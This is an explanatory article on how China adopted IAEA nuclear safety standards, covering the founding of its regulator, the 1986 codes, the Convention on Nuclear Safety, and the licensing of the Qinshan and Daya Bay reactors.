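# China's adoption of international nuclear safety standards, from Daya Bay to today

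## What are the international nuclear safety standards, and what counts as adopting them?

When governments refer to "international nuclear safety standards", they usually mean those published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous United Nations body based in Vienna. China joined the agency in 1984. In October of that year, the government founded a regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA, unrelated to the American agency with the same initials), which issued its first safety codes in 1986, based on IAEA texts. China's first large nuclear power station, at Daya Bay in Guangdong province, has two French reactors that began commercial operation in 1993 and 1994. China now has about 65 licensed reactors and designs its own.

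The standards therefore entered Chinese rules before the country had any power reactors running. It is harder to establish whether regulators and plant managers follow them when doing so is expensive, because the texts are general, states are not required to obey them, and even a badly run plant may by luck go decades without the accidents they are meant to prevent.

### A pressurised water reactor and its layers of protection

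Most Chinese power reactors are pressurised water reactors. The fuel is uranium oxide, which manufacturers press into ceramic pellets and seal in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. A large core holds some 40,000 of these tubes. When uranium nuclei split, they release heat and neutrons, and the neutrons split more nuclei. Pumps push water past the fuel tubes at around 155 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at 300 degrees Celsius. The hot water then runs through thousands of narrow tubes inside the steam generators and boils a separate supply of water outside them. Only the steam from this separate supply goes to the turbine.

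The water around the fuel also slows the neutrons down, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium, so a reactor of this type that loses its water also loses its chain reaction. Operators control the reaction with boron, which absorbs neutrons, and with absorbing rods that drop into the core within seconds when a safety system trips. Dropping the rods ends the fission, but the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and keep giving off heat. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces around 200 in the first moments after shutdown and about 15 a day later. Much of reactor safety consists of removing this heat, because without cooling the water boils away, the cladding overheats and reacts with steam to form hydrogen, and the fuel eventually melts.

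In training slides, the IAEA (2024) lists three fundamental safety functions for a design: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat, and confining radioactive material. Three physical barriers confine the material. The cladding, which consists of tubes around the fuel, keeps the radioactive fragments inside. If some of these tubes crack, the reactor circuit (the steel vessel, its pipes and the steam generator tubes) holds the contaminated water. The containment, a thick concrete building around the circuit, usually with a steel lining, can withstand the steam pressure from a burst pipe.

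If a large pipe bursts, pressure in the circuit falls, and the protection system drops the control rods and starts the emergency cooling. Tanks of borated water under gas pressure empty into the circuit without pumps. Pumps inject more water from a large storage tank. When that tank runs low, they draw up the water that has collected on the containment floor, which is cooled and sent back into the circuit. Diesel generators power the pumps if the grid fails.

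Engineers use the term defence in depth for several independent layers of protection, arranged so that one failure does not lead to a release of radioactivity. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) uses five levels. The first is sound design and construction, which prevent faults. The second is control systems and alarms, which catch the faults that occur anyway. The third is emergency systems, such as core cooling, which deal with the accidents that the designers planned for. The fourth is further equipment and procedures to protect the containment if those systems fail and the fuel starts to melt. The fifth is evacuation, shelter and iodine tablets for people outside the plant.

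The layers can limit the harm when a plant's staff make mistakes. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but the containment kept almost all of the radioactivity inside. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no containment of that kind.

Layers of protection make it harder to judge a plant's safety from outside. If each layer can fail without consequences as long as the others hold, a plant can run for years without an accident despite a neglected pump or a falsified weld record. The absence of a serious accident therefore doesn't show whether a country has followed the rules closely, because it may not yet have needed the layer that somebody neglected.

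### What the IAEA writes, and whom it binds

The texts China used in the 1980s came from the Nuclear Safety Standards programme (NUSS), which the IAEA began in 1974, when a growing number of countries were planning their first reactors. Its core was five codes. The code on government organisation described the regulator a state needs before it licenses anything, including its legal powers and its procedure for reviewing applications. The siting code covered matters such as earthquakes, floods and the population around a plant. The design code covered the reactor and its safety systems, and the operation code covered operating limits, staff and maintenance. The quality assurance code covered the checks and records a builder or operator uses to show that work was done as specified. Several dozen guides recommended methods for meeting the codes. The NNSA's 1986 codes cover siting, design, operation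 and quality assurance, according to the Chinese Government's *The National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1998).

The IAEA has since rearranged its standards into three tiers. The top tier is a short volume of safety fundamentals, which states one objective and ten principles. The second tier is the requirements, written with "shall". Some apply to all nuclear activities and others to one kind of installation, such as those for the design of power plants. The third tier is the guides, written with "should", which recommend ways of meeting the requirements. Committees of experts and officials nominated by member states oversee the drafts, and the IAEA's Board of Governors approves the fundamentals and the requirements. *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), puts the total at more than 200 published standards.

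Even the middle tier is very general. Requirement 7 in the design volume of the IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* requires a design to incorporate defence in depth, with levels that are independent "as far as is practicable". The few paragraphs of explanation that follow do not specify how many emergency cooling trains a plant needs, how far apart the pumps should stand, or when separation becomes too expensive to be practicable. Daya Bay has two trains of emergency cooling, while the EPR, the later European design that China built at Taishan, has four. A regulator could find both designs compatible with the requirement. The aim of the whole volume, "the highest standards of safety that can reasonably be achieved", also leaves the national regulator to decide what is reasonable. When the IAEA revised the volume after the 2011 Fukushima accident, it also issued an 84-page companion because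 some of the new requirements "could lead to different interpretations" (IAEA 2016).

States generally do not have to follow the IAEA's safety standards. The agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* lets states adopt its principles "at their own discretion", but they bind the IAEA itself and any state for operations that the agency assists. According to a legal article from the IAEA, this exception comes from Article III.A.6 of the agency's Statute, which requires a state that receives technical or reactor assistance to sign an agreement to apply the standards to the assisted work. China has had an agreement on technical assistance in force since June 1990, according to the IAEA's record of its treaties. The agreement covers the assisted projects, and Chinese law governs the rest of the country's fleet.

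Some governments turn the design requirements into national regulations, and others use them to fill out rules they already have, according to IAEA training material (2025). Britain does the latter. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) used the standards as a benchmark when it reviewed its own assessment principles. How closely a country copies the standards is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a country with an experienced regulator may meet every requirement while copying little, and a newcomer may translate the whole set but lack the engineers to enforce it.

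### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Some of these principles do have the force of a treaty. According to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024), government experts negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety between 1992 and 1994, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and based its duties largely on the safety fundamentals the agency had published in 1993. China signed the convention on 20 September 1994, the day it opened for signature, and ratified it on 9 April 1996, according to IAEA records. It entered into force on 24 October 1996. China does not join every nuclear treaty, and the same records list it as outside those on civil liability for nuclear damage.

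The articles reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text* set broad duties. Each party must have safety regulations, a licensing system, inspections and a regulator with adequate authority, staff and money (Articles 7 and 8). It must effectively separate the regulator from bodies that promote nuclear energy. The licence holder bears the prime responsibility for safety (Article 9), and designs must provide several reliable levels of protection (Article 18). Most articles require a party to take "the appropriate steps", and each party judges for itself what is appropriate. Article 6 goes furthest, requiring a state to improve its existing plants as far as is reasonably practicable and, if it cannot bring one up to standard, to plan to shut it down. The state may consider energy supply and social and economic effects when timing the closure. The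 preamble describes the convention as a commitment to the application of fundamental safety principles "rather than of detailed safety standards".

Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety supervise one another through reports. Roughly every three years, each party reports on how it meets each obligation, and the others read the report, send written questions and discuss it in groups in Vienna. For the April 2026 meeting, reports were due on 1 September 2025, questions on 15 December and answers on 16 March. The Contracting Parties' *Summary Report* (2026) records 5,481 written questions, 79 of which were never answered. Thirteen of the 98 parties filed no report, and another eleven, including China, filed late. Most of the other late filers, such as Chile, Kuwait and Peru, have no power reactors. The summary gives no figure for how late China was. A late report leaves other parties less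 time for questions, which matters more for a country with one of the world's largest reactor fleets than for one without any reactors. China did submit questions or comments of its own, and it was one of three countries that gave presentations at the session on strengthening national regulators.

A state that falls short of its obligations under the Convention on Nuclear Safety faces no penalty. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the treaty's meaning consult one another at a meeting. Article 27 keeps the debates on national reports confidential, though the reports go online within 90 days of a meeting unless the state objects. Each country group sorts its findings into good practices, areas of good performance, challenges and suggestions, with no category for a breach. The group includes the reviewed state and agrees its report by consensus. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, in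 *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, calls the treaty an "incentive convention", and the negotiators used the same term in the preamble.

The IAEA's brief for governments, *International legal framework for nuclear safety* (2022), overstates what the Convention can do when it says the Convention assures that national arrangements "conform to international standards". The other parties mostly review what a government reports about itself. In the 1998 report, for instance, the Chinese Government stated that the cladding at its two operating plants met the technical specifications and that leakage from the reactor circuit and the containment was far below the limits. This may well have been true, and the other parties could ask for the supporting figures, but the Convention gave them no right to send anyone to check.

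The argument for the arrangement is that it puts pressure on regulators earlier, while they prepare their reports at home. To write the report, a regulator has to go through its own system article by article with the operators, knowing that engineers from other countries will read the result and ask in three years what became of the last round of suggestions. This probably helps a regulator that wants to do better and needs arguments to use with its own ministry. It has less effect on a government that files late or objects to publication. In 2026 the parties conceded that a relatively high number of states had only partly met their duties in the review, as presidents of earlier meetings had also noted.

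### Engineering codes, home regulators and fellow operators

Engineering codes supply the detail that IAEA requirements leave out, such as the steel, the forging, the shape of the welds and the tests on them for a pressure vessel. The best known is the boiler and pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which has a section on nuclear components. French industry has its own RCC codes (rules of design and construction), whose volume on mechanical equipment grew out of the ASME code and French manufacturing practice. A code has legal effect at a plant once the regulator accepts it into the licensing basis, the full set of rules, engineering codes and commitments against which the plant is licensed.

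A buyer of a foreign reactor also relies on the regulator in the vendor's country. If that regulator has already licensed an operating plant of the same design, called the reference plant, the buyer's own regulator can start from the existing review and concentrate on what differs, such as the site, the cooling water and the staff. This saves a young regulator a lot of work, but it also means that some of the most important safety judgements about the plant are made abroad, under foreign rules.

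Operators also watch one another through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the world's nuclear utilities founded in 1989, after Chernobyl. Teams from other member companies visit a plant, observe the work and give their findings to its management, which usually keeps them private. WANO has no legal power. It relies on operators' shared interest in preventing accidents, since an accident at one plant can lead to reactor closures elsewhere.

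Chinese plants are subject to rules from many sources, so it is hard to tell what the IAEA texts achieve by themselves. A plant may meet an IAEA requirement because a Chinese regulator enforced it, or because a French engineer had already followed it in the design before the contract reached China.

### Adoption on paper and in practice

John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) gave sociologists their standard account of rules that exist without governing anything. They argued that organisations such as schools and hospitals adopt formal structures because the world around them regards those structures as proper, and then shield their daily work from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. An organisation that decouples gets the good reputation that comes with a rule without having to follow it, and it tends to keep inspection light, because close inspection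 would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling most where results are hard to measure. A power station's electricity output is easy to measure but its safety margin is not, so the safety rules are where a plant could decouple most easily.

Legal scholars have been more hopeful. Harold Koh's *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997) describes how governments meet repeatedly over a rule, argue about its meaning and gradually take it into their own law and habits. The review meetings in Vienna resemble this process of repeated contact. Koh used the word "obedience" only for conduct that follows from a norm an actor has made its own. He distinguished it from conduct driven by reward and punishment, and from conduct that merely coincides with a rule, as the French engineer's design did.

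Ann Kent's *China, the United Nations, and Human Rights* (1999) distinguishes five levels of compliance with a treaty: joining it, filing the reports, doing what the supervising body asks, writing the norms into domestic law, and applying them in practice. A government can manage the early levels without reaching the last. The same levels apply to reactor safety, but Beijing has more reason of its own to want the nuclear rules to work. Human rights treaties constrain the Chinese state's power, whereas a reactor accident would hurt the state badly. A plant manager with a production target, or officials in a province short of electricity, may not feel that motive as strongly.

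Two terms follow from this literature. Formal adoption means that a standard is written into the rules, whether or not it is followed in practice. Internalisation means that the regulator and the plants apply the standard as their own, even when this takes extra money or time and nobody outside is watching. A plant that follows a rule only because it fears the inspector falls between the two. It has gone well beyond formal adoption, and its motive hardly matters to the people living nearby as long as the inspector keeps coming.

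Evidence on China's position comes from three levels. The text of the rules is the easiest to check. Anyone can compare China's binding codes (numbered HAF) and its guides with recommended methods (HAD) to the IAEA originals, though a match proves very little beyond formal adoption.

The next level of adoption concerns the regulator's powers and staff. It depends on whether the NNSA can refuse a licence or halt construction, whether other ministries can overrule it, and whether it has enough engineers to check what operators submit. Laws and staff numbers provide part of the evidence, as do IRRS missions, which are reviews by foreign regulators that a country invites through the IAEA. However, the IAEA (2010) stressed that such a mission to China was "not an inspection, nor an audit".

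Conduct at the plants is the most important level of adoption and has the worst data. Operators report their own incidents, so a low count can mean good work or reluctance to report. IAEA teams review single plants in OSART missions, again by invitation and with notice, and WANO's findings seldom become public. More useful evidence comes from cases where somebody had to choose between safety and other goals, such as whether to shut down a reactor that the rules would still have allowed to run. Even this evidence is biased, because outsiders hear only of the choices that became public, while internalisation also covers those that did not.

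## Why did China build its regulator around IAEA codes?

China had been running reactors for more than twenty years before its government needed safety rules for a power station. The Chinese Government dates the country's nuclear industry to 1955 and says its work from the late 1950s to the 1970s was mainly for national defence. During those years the state opened uranium mines, trained engineers and built reactors and fuel plants, largely under one ministry. That ministry ran the plants and decided whether they were safe enough, and nobody outside it issued licences.

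The reforms that began in 1978 brought civilian nuclear work. Wang Shu, speaking for China at the IAEA's General Conference in October 1983, gave the economic reason. China was rich in coal and hydroelectric power, but too little of either reached the coast, and the shortage was holding back industry there, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1984). In the early 1980s the State Council, China's cabinet, decided to build two nuclear power stations. Qinshan, on the coast south of Shanghai, would have one Chinese-designed reactor of about 300 megawatts. Daya Bay, close to Hong Kong, would have two much larger reactors from France.

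Chinese officials started work on nuclear safety rules in 1982, when China had no nuclear regulator and was not a member of the IAEA. Several departments collected the nuclear laws of countries that already had power reactors, along with the IAEA's codes and guides. Lando Zech, chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, later wrote that Chinese and American safety bodies had cooperated actively since signing a protocol in 1981.

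### A seat in Vienna and an office in Beijing

China applied to join the IAEA on 5 September 1983, according to the IAEA's *Application for Membership of the Agency* (1983), a Romanian memorandum. The General Conference admitted it by acclamation five weeks later, and membership took effect on 1 January 1984. The government in Beijing probably could have taken part years earlier if it had wanted to, because the agency's Board of Governors had recognised the People's Republic as China's only legitimate representative, at Taiwan's expense, in December 1971.

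Wang told the conference that China was ready to learn from other countries and expected to benefit from the agency's assistance. Most of the rest of his speech concerned Taiwan and safeguards, which are the inspections and accounts the IAEA uses to check that civil nuclear material doesn't go into weapons. The record of the speech does not mention reactor safety. The CIA's *China's Entry into the IAEA* (1983), a secret memorandum from the same week, does not mention safety either. Its analysts worried about Chinese exports of uranium and heavy water without safeguards, and about who would have to make room for China on the agency's board.

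The government founded the NNSA in October 1984 and attached it to the State Science and Technology Commission, the ministry-level body for research policy. A group of Hong Kong legislators gave a good account of the new office after they went to Beijing in September 1986 to ask about Daya Bay. Their report, with the speeches they heard, is in a British Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) file, the Hong Kong Department's *Guangdong nuclear power station project at Daya Bay* (1986).

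The NNSA's officials gave the visitors a chart that put their office "directly under State Council" and did not show the commission. The office had six divisions: administration, regulations, research, inspection, and two for reviewing and licensing plants. A regional office in Shanghai would oversee Qinshan, and one in Guangdong, still under construction, would oversee Daya Bay. A committee of 25 specialists advised on technical questions. According to the FCO Hong Kong Department file, there were eight inspectors in total for the two sites.

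The NNSA's first head, Jiang Shengjie, came from the industry he was to regulate. According to a short profile by British officials in the FCO Hong Kong Department's *Daya Bay nuclear power station project* (1987), he had been chief engineer of a large nuclear plant in the north-west and then a vice-minister in the nuclear ministry. While running the NNSA, he was still director of the ministry's science and technology committee. By the end of the decade the NNSA's director was Zhou Ping, almost certainly the vice-minister for nuclear industry who had received the Hong Kong visitors.

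These appointments fit poorly with the IAEA's recommendation to separate regulator from promoter. But it's hard to see where else the government could have found people who understood reactors, when nearly all of them had worked for one ministry for thirty years. The officials told the visitors that they exercised their powers independently and free from interference by "executive decisions". But their office was two years old and no station was operating yet, so they could have had little occasion to test this.

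### The rules of 1986

On 7 July 1986 the NNSA issued its four codes on siting, design, operation and quality assurance, with the State Council's approval. Officials told the Hong Kong visitors that they had drafted the codes according to the IAEA's NUSS codes, and that they had also consulted American, French, West German and Japanese rules and adopted what suited Chinese conditions.

Chinese officials have made stronger and weaker claims about how closely China's nuclear safety codes follow the IAEA's. Zhou Ping, in his speech in the FCO Hong Kong Department file, claimed that the four codes "conform with" the texts of the IAEA and of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a body of experts that recommends dose limits. Twelve years later, in its report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the Chinese Government wrote only that it had "consulted" the IAEA's codes and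 guides. Zhou wanted to reassure his audience, and said in the same speech that the visit would help to allay Hong Kong's anxiety. Only a comparison of the texts can settle how close the Chinese codes are to the IAEA's.

The NNSA also adopted the IAEA's distinction between "shall" and "should". According to an NNSA speech in the FCO Hong Kong Department file, an operator that departs from a guide has to prove to the NNSA that its own method is safe. This suits a country that expects to buy reactors from several suppliers, since each can keep its own engineering practice as long as the operator can defend it. It also puts a heavy load on the regulator, because judging whether an unfamiliar method is as safe as the recommended one is harder than checking that a plant followed the recommended one. That judgment takes experienced engineers, and China had few of them outside the industry.

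In September 1986, NNSA staff were still compiling rules on nuclear materials, radiation protection, transport, research reactors, emergencies and compensation for damage. The State Council had not yet approved the general regulation that would give the regulator its powers. It did so on 29 October.

The State Council's 1986 regulation on the supervision of safety at civil nuclear installations (*中华人民共和国民用核设施安全监督管理条例*) gives the NNSA the power to license plants and to send inspectors into any site where companies build or run one. Under Article 9, an operator must submit a preliminary safety analysis report and obtain a construction permit before it starts building. It also needs approval before loading fuel and a licence before regular operation. Article 18 lets the NNSA order an operator to stop any activity that endangers safety, and Article 21 lets it close a site or revoke a licence.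 An operator that challenges a revocation in court must stop the licensed activity while the case is pending.

Article 19 gives operators the right to refuse any demand that would harm safety, whoever makes it, but they must carry out the NNSA's compulsory orders. In principle, a plant manager could refuse a superior's demand to keep the reactor running when that would be unsafe, but the article does not protect the manager's career afterwards.

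The NNSA had to work with more powerful bodies. Under Article 11, it must consult other ministries and the provincial government before granting a permit, and they have three months to reply. Under Article 6, the ministry that owns a plant remains responsible for managing its safety and helps draft the safety rules. Such arrangements are common because ministries know their own plants, but they also give the owners an early chance to soften a rule.

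The NNSA adopted the NUSS codes on four technical subjects but left out the fifth, the organisation of government. The cabinet covered much of that subject separately in its October regulation. The regulation had to come from above the NNSA, because an office founded in 1984 could hardly define its own powers over older ministries.

### Why the IAEA's texts

The most convincing explanation is that China had decided to build two power stations and had no civil rules for licensing them. The dates support this, since officials began collecting foreign rules at about the time the State Council decided on the stations. China also had little domestic experience to draw on, as Chinese researchers told the Hong Kong visitors that the Cultural Revolution and a shortage of money had set their nuclear work back by about ten years.

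This explains why China looked abroad, where it could also have chosen American or French rules. American rules were the most detailed in the world, but American lawyers and engineers had written them for American plants. French rules would have suited the French reactors at Daya Bay better than the Chinese one at Qinshan. The NUSS codes were short and general, and no vendor owned them, so officials could apply the same four texts to both plants and borrow details elsewhere. That is probably why the IAEA's codes became the framework and national rules the supplement, though this is an inference from the texts, and no Chinese official is on record as saying so.

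China began work on the rules more than a year before it applied to join the IAEA, so membership cannot have been the cause. Nor would membership have obliged China to adopt the codes. It did make the work easier. The visitors' report describes membership as a channel for information and experience on safety, and the agency helped China run training courses in quality assurance.

Pressure from foreign suppliers gave China a reason to join the IAEA and accept some inspections, but it does not explain why China adopted the agency's safety codes. The suppliers' governments were concerned about weapons, which a safety code for pumps and pipes would not have addressed. The CIA's analysts expected Chinese membership to ease nuclear cooperation with Japan and the United States, and thought that some suppliers might refuse to help with power reactors if they caught China exporting material without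 safeguards. American companies could not sell China a reactor without an agreement between the two governments. President Reagan submitted one to Congress in 1985, but it took almost 13 years to take practical effect, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015).

On safety, the supplier's influence came through France. An NNSA speech in the FCO Hong Kong Department file gives the purchase of a French plant as the reason for a letter of intent on cooperation with the French safety authority, which already oversaw 47 reactors. If suppliers had dictated the Chinese codes, the codes would probably look French, and Beijing would have had little need for the IAEA's general set. The influence of lenders is even harder to document. Foreign credit paid for much of Daya Bay, and banks would naturally prefer a plant that a regulator had licensed, but their influence is a guess based on that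 preference, with no loan condition to support it.

Chernobyl may have hurried the final approval of the codes, and it certainly gave officials a reason to publicise them, but it cannot explain their content. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and the codes appeared ten weeks later, but officials had by then been drafting them for four years. The State Council was also already making nuclear rules. *Nuclear Safety* (1986), a letter to London from a diplomat at the British Embassy, Peking, summarised a State Council notice dated 29 March, four weeks before the accident. The notice made operators of nuclear stations liable for radiation damage to third parties, with up to 300 million yuan from the government if the operator's share did not cover it.

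Chernobyl most clearly affected China's emergency planning. According to *China's Nuclear Emergency Preparedness*, a government white paper published by China Daily, China kept its policy of building nuclear power after the accident and began work on emergency preparedness in 1986. On 26 September of that year, a week after the Hong Kong visitors met the NNSA, China signed two new IAEA conventions, on early notification of accidents and assistance after them. The domestic emergency regulation that the NNSA was preparing in 1986 did not come out until 1993, when Qinshan was already running.

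China kept away from the IAEA through the 1970s, and it would hardly have copied the agency's codes without a general opening to international bodies. That opening went further in September 1985, when Zhou Ping surprised the IAEA's General Conference by offering to put some civilian plants under safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported.

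China was selective about what it accepted, however. Wang Shu had told the IAEA conference in 1983 that joining the agency did not change China's position on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he called discriminatory. China adopted what helped its power programme and required it to give up little sovereignty. The safety codes helped the programme, and they left China in control because they gave foreign inspectors no right of entry and Chinese officials could change the wording at any time.

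A less flattering explanation, drawn from Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, is that China adopted the codes for the sake of its reputation. Some evidence supports this. Zhou presented the codes to the legislators as proof of international quality, and foreign governments responded favourably. In 1987 a British host told a visiting NNSA delegation that its founding as an independent body was welcome and would reassure people in Hong Kong, according to the FCO Hong Kong Department file. But officials drafted the codes several years before the anxiety in Hong Kong, and Qinshan had hardly any foreign audience to impress. Reputation probably explains how officials talked about the codes better than it explains why they wrote them.

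### Qinshan, begun before the codes

Construction of Qinshan began in March 1985, five months after the NNSA was founded. The four codes came sixteen months later, and the rule requiring operators to get a permit before building came three months after that. The State Council's regulation has no clause on plants already under construction, so the NNSA had to decide what to do with a half-built station whose design nobody had checked against Chinese safety codes, because none existed when work began.

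According to the Chinese Government's evaluation of existing plants, Qinshan's designers referred to foreign standards and rules, and the regulator reviewed the plant retrospectively once the codes were in force. The IAEA had drawn its codes largely from the practice of countries with established reactor programmes, so a designer who worked from those countries' standards would have met many of the codes' requirements without having read them.

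How much a late review can correct depends on what the builders have already finished. Analyses are the easiest to redo. If engineers assumed too much flow from the emergency pumps when they calculated the consequences of a burst pipe, the regulator can order a new calculation and, if the result is bad, lower the plant's permitted power. Operating limits, procedures, training and most equipment can also change until the plant starts. A reviewer who finds the backup electricity supply too weak can ask for another diesel generator if there is room for it.

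Concrete is much harder to correct. Nobody enlarges a finished containment, even if a new calculation gives a higher steam pressure than the designers expected. If one flood could reach two emergency pumps in adjoining rooms, the builder can add a watertight door but can't easily move the rooms apart. The site cannot change at all, and the reactor vessel is nearly as fixed. Inspectors can examine its welds again with ultrasound, but the steel keeps any impurities that will make it brittle faster under neutron radiation.

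Builders have to make quality assurance records during the work because some evidence cannot be recovered later. The records include which welder made a joint, the details on the steel certificate, and how a sample of the fresh concrete performed. According to the FCO Hong Kong Department file, NNSA experts met in July 1986 for a preliminary evaluation of the quality assurance plans at Qinshan and Guangdong. Construction at Qinshan had begun more than a year earlier. If a record from that first year was missing, the builder could drill out and test a core of concrete, but could not recover the conditions under which a crew had poured the rest.

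A late review also changes what counts as reasonable. The IAEA asks for the highest level of safety that can reasonably be achieved. Separating two pump rooms costs almost nothing while the plant is still a drawing. Once the walls are up, the same change means demolition and months of delay, and an honest regulator may conclude that it is no longer reasonable. Two plants can therefore pass review under the same rule with different margins of safety.

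The NNSA had both the time and the authority to insist on corrections at Qinshan. The plant began operating in December 1991, more than five years after the codes appeared, and it needed the regulator's approval before it could load fuel. IAEA teams visited before and after the plant started, on OSART missions, which look mainly at how people run a plant and much less at its design. From 1977 the American regulator had likewise compared a group of its oldest reactors with newer requirements and decided case by case which differences justified changes.

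The Chinese Government concluded in 1998 that its reviews and several years of operation had shown Qinshan to be safe. Its brief account of the retrospective review lists no changes that the NNSA required, so an outside reader cannot tell whether the regulator used its power over the plant's start or mostly confirmed the designers' work. Daya Bay, where construction began in 1987, was the first Chinese nuclear power station whose owner needed a permit before starting to build.

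## How was Daya Bay licensed?

The Guangdong Nuclear Power Joint Venture Company needed this permit. A Chinese state investor owned 75 per cent of it, and a subsidiary of China Light and Power, the larger of Hong Kong's two electricity companies, owned 25 per cent. Guangdong was short of electricity, but China was short of foreign currency, so the partners planned to sell about 70 per cent of the output in Hong Kong and repay the foreign loans from the proceeds. *From Chooz to the Ling’ao NPP* (Chen and Li, 2024) traces how French reactor technology reached China and records that the planners described the scheme as borrowing money for chickens and repaying it by selling the eggs.

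Hong Kong was a British colony, and the British government wanted part of the order. According to Chen and Li, Britain threatened that Hong Kong would not buy the electricity. China eventually gave the contract for the turbines and generators to Britain's General Electric Company (GEC). The French company Framatome supplied the nuclear island, the reactor with its cooling circuit and safety systems. Électricité de France (EDF), the French state utility, took overall technical responsibility. Its engineers designed the station as a whole, wrote the specifications for the main equipment and directed the commissioning. The parties signed the main contracts in September 1986, according to a briefing in the files of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's Hong Kong Department.

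### The reference plant

Framatome sold the joint venture two reactors of its M310 model, which has three cooling loops, each with its own pump and steam generator. Chen and Li identify the reference plant as units 5 and 6 at Gravelines, on the French coast near Dunkirk. The Gravelines units belonged to a long series of nearly identical French reactors descended from the Westinghouse design used at North Anna in Virginia.

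Reviewers who work from a reference plant check whether each pump, pipe and control circuit in the new plant matches the one in the reference plant. If it doesn't, the applicant has to justify the change with new calculations or tests. The NNSA badly needed this shortcut because nobody in China had run a reactor of this type and size, and the builders began work on the first unit in August 1987, less than a year after the main contracts.

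The method depends on a complete list of differences, and Daya Bay had several. Framatome raised the reactor's thermal power from 2,785 to 2,905 megawatts to make the model more competitive, and fitted pumps and steam generators developed for larger French reactors. The extra power adds about four per cent to the heat that must be removed after a shutdown, which narrows the margins in the accident calculations unless the new components make up for it. Chen and Li date the French safety authorities' approval of this version to March 1984, more than two years before the NNSA had a design code to judge it by.

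Some of GEC's equipment was also new, since the generator and the high-pressure section of the turbine were prototypes. And the French review could not settle any questions about the site, where the sea is warmer than at Dunkirk and typhoons are common.

### Three safety reports

When the partners first studied the project, they expected to combine foreign nuclear practice with China's rules for fossil-fuelled power stations and a draft environmental law. By 1986 the NNSA had a procedure that required the applicant to submit a preliminary, a final and a revised final safety analysis report. The NNSA wrote provisional rules for Guangdong before the State Council issued its general regulation that October. NNSA officials assured Hong Kong visitors that the provisional rules and the regulation followed the same principles, according to a speech in the FCO Hong Kong Department file.

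The applicant first submits a preliminary report, before construction begins. According to the Chinese Government's 1998 account, the applicant also submits a quality assurance programme and the approvals of the feasibility study and the environmental assessment. The NNSA then judges whether a plant built on the proposed design principles would be safe and, if so, issues the construction permit.

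The final report is due before the first fuel goes into the reactor, when the NNSA checks whether the builders kept to the approved design and whether the quality assurance records are complete. Repairs are still easy at this stage because fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, so workers can reach nearly every part of the plant. They become harder once the chain reaction has run, because the reactor circuit then stays radioactive for decades.

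Once the NNSA had approved fuel loading, the staff started the reactor, raised the power in steps and tested whether the plant behaved as the designers had calculated. The joint venture then had to revise the final report and submit it with the test results. The NNSA compared the results with the design and reviewed the operating limits before granting the operating licence. Control room operators also needed personal licences, which the NNSA granted after an examination.

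The NNSA asked the joint venture to lay out its reports according to Regulatory Guide 1.70 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which prescribes 17 chapters, from the site to quality assurance. The Americans added a chapter on human factors after the Three Mile Island accident. Where the guide refers to American regulations and standards, the joint venture could use French ones. The NNSA's reviewers also studied the American Standard Review Plan, some 2,200 pages of instructions on what to examine in each chapter and what to accept. They also consulted France's Institute for Nuclear Protection and Safety (IPSN), which did technical analysis for the French safety authority. An imported plant could use its home country's standards only if it also complied with the Chinese codes.

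The American chapter headings suited the French reactor because it was derived from American designs, and using them did not commit anyone to American technical requirements. But the IAEA-based codes had little effect in this arrangement, because they were so general that a plant already licensed in France would rarely fail them. The numerical limits that engineers had to meet came from French rules.

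It also gave the reviewers the difficult job of judging whether a French limit gave equal protection where it differed from the criterion in the American review plan. The NNSA had a team of about 120 people for this, most with more than twenty years in the nuclear and electrical industries, but none of them had taken a large power reactor through licensing in China. IPSN's experts had experience with licensing large reactors, but they had gained it on the same family of reactors, so they could easily have carried an oversight from the French review into the Chinese one.

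The site was chosen before any of these steps. The Shenzhen Government dates the choice to September 1983, nearly three years before the NNSA issued its siting code. Officials told the Hong Kong visitors who asked about this order that the code did not prescribe a site, only what a developer must consider at the chosen one, according to the visitors' report in the FCO Hong Kong Department file. Groundwater under a site, for example, would require precautions against contaminating it, and the safety report would determine which ones. Engineers do treat most hazards this way, but, as at Qinshan, the regulator became involved too late to ask for a different site.

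### Following the control rods through the reports

The control rods are an example of what each report has to establish. Clusters of thin absorbing rods hang above the core from electromagnetic latches. According to a description in the FCO Hong Kong Department file, operators move them to start the reactor and adjust its power. In an emergency, the protection system cuts the current, the latches release, and the rods fall under their own weight through guide tubes into the fuel. This takes about two seconds and requires no pump or power supply.

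Those seconds matter because the core at full power produces 2,905 megajoules of heat each second, enough to boil away more than a tonne of water. If the coolant pumps lose electricity, the flow past the fuel starts to fall at once, and the rods have to reduce the power before the cladding overheats.

In a preliminary report laid out in the American format, the chapter on the reactor describes the control rods, latches and guide tubes, and the chapter on instruments lists the signals that release the rods. The accident calculations, in a separate chapter, use an assumed drop time. Engineers usually also make the pessimistic assumption that the most effective cluster sticks and doesn't fall. The drop time has yet to be demonstrated at the new plant at this stage, but reviewers can check it against measurements from the reference plant if the rods and tubes are the same.

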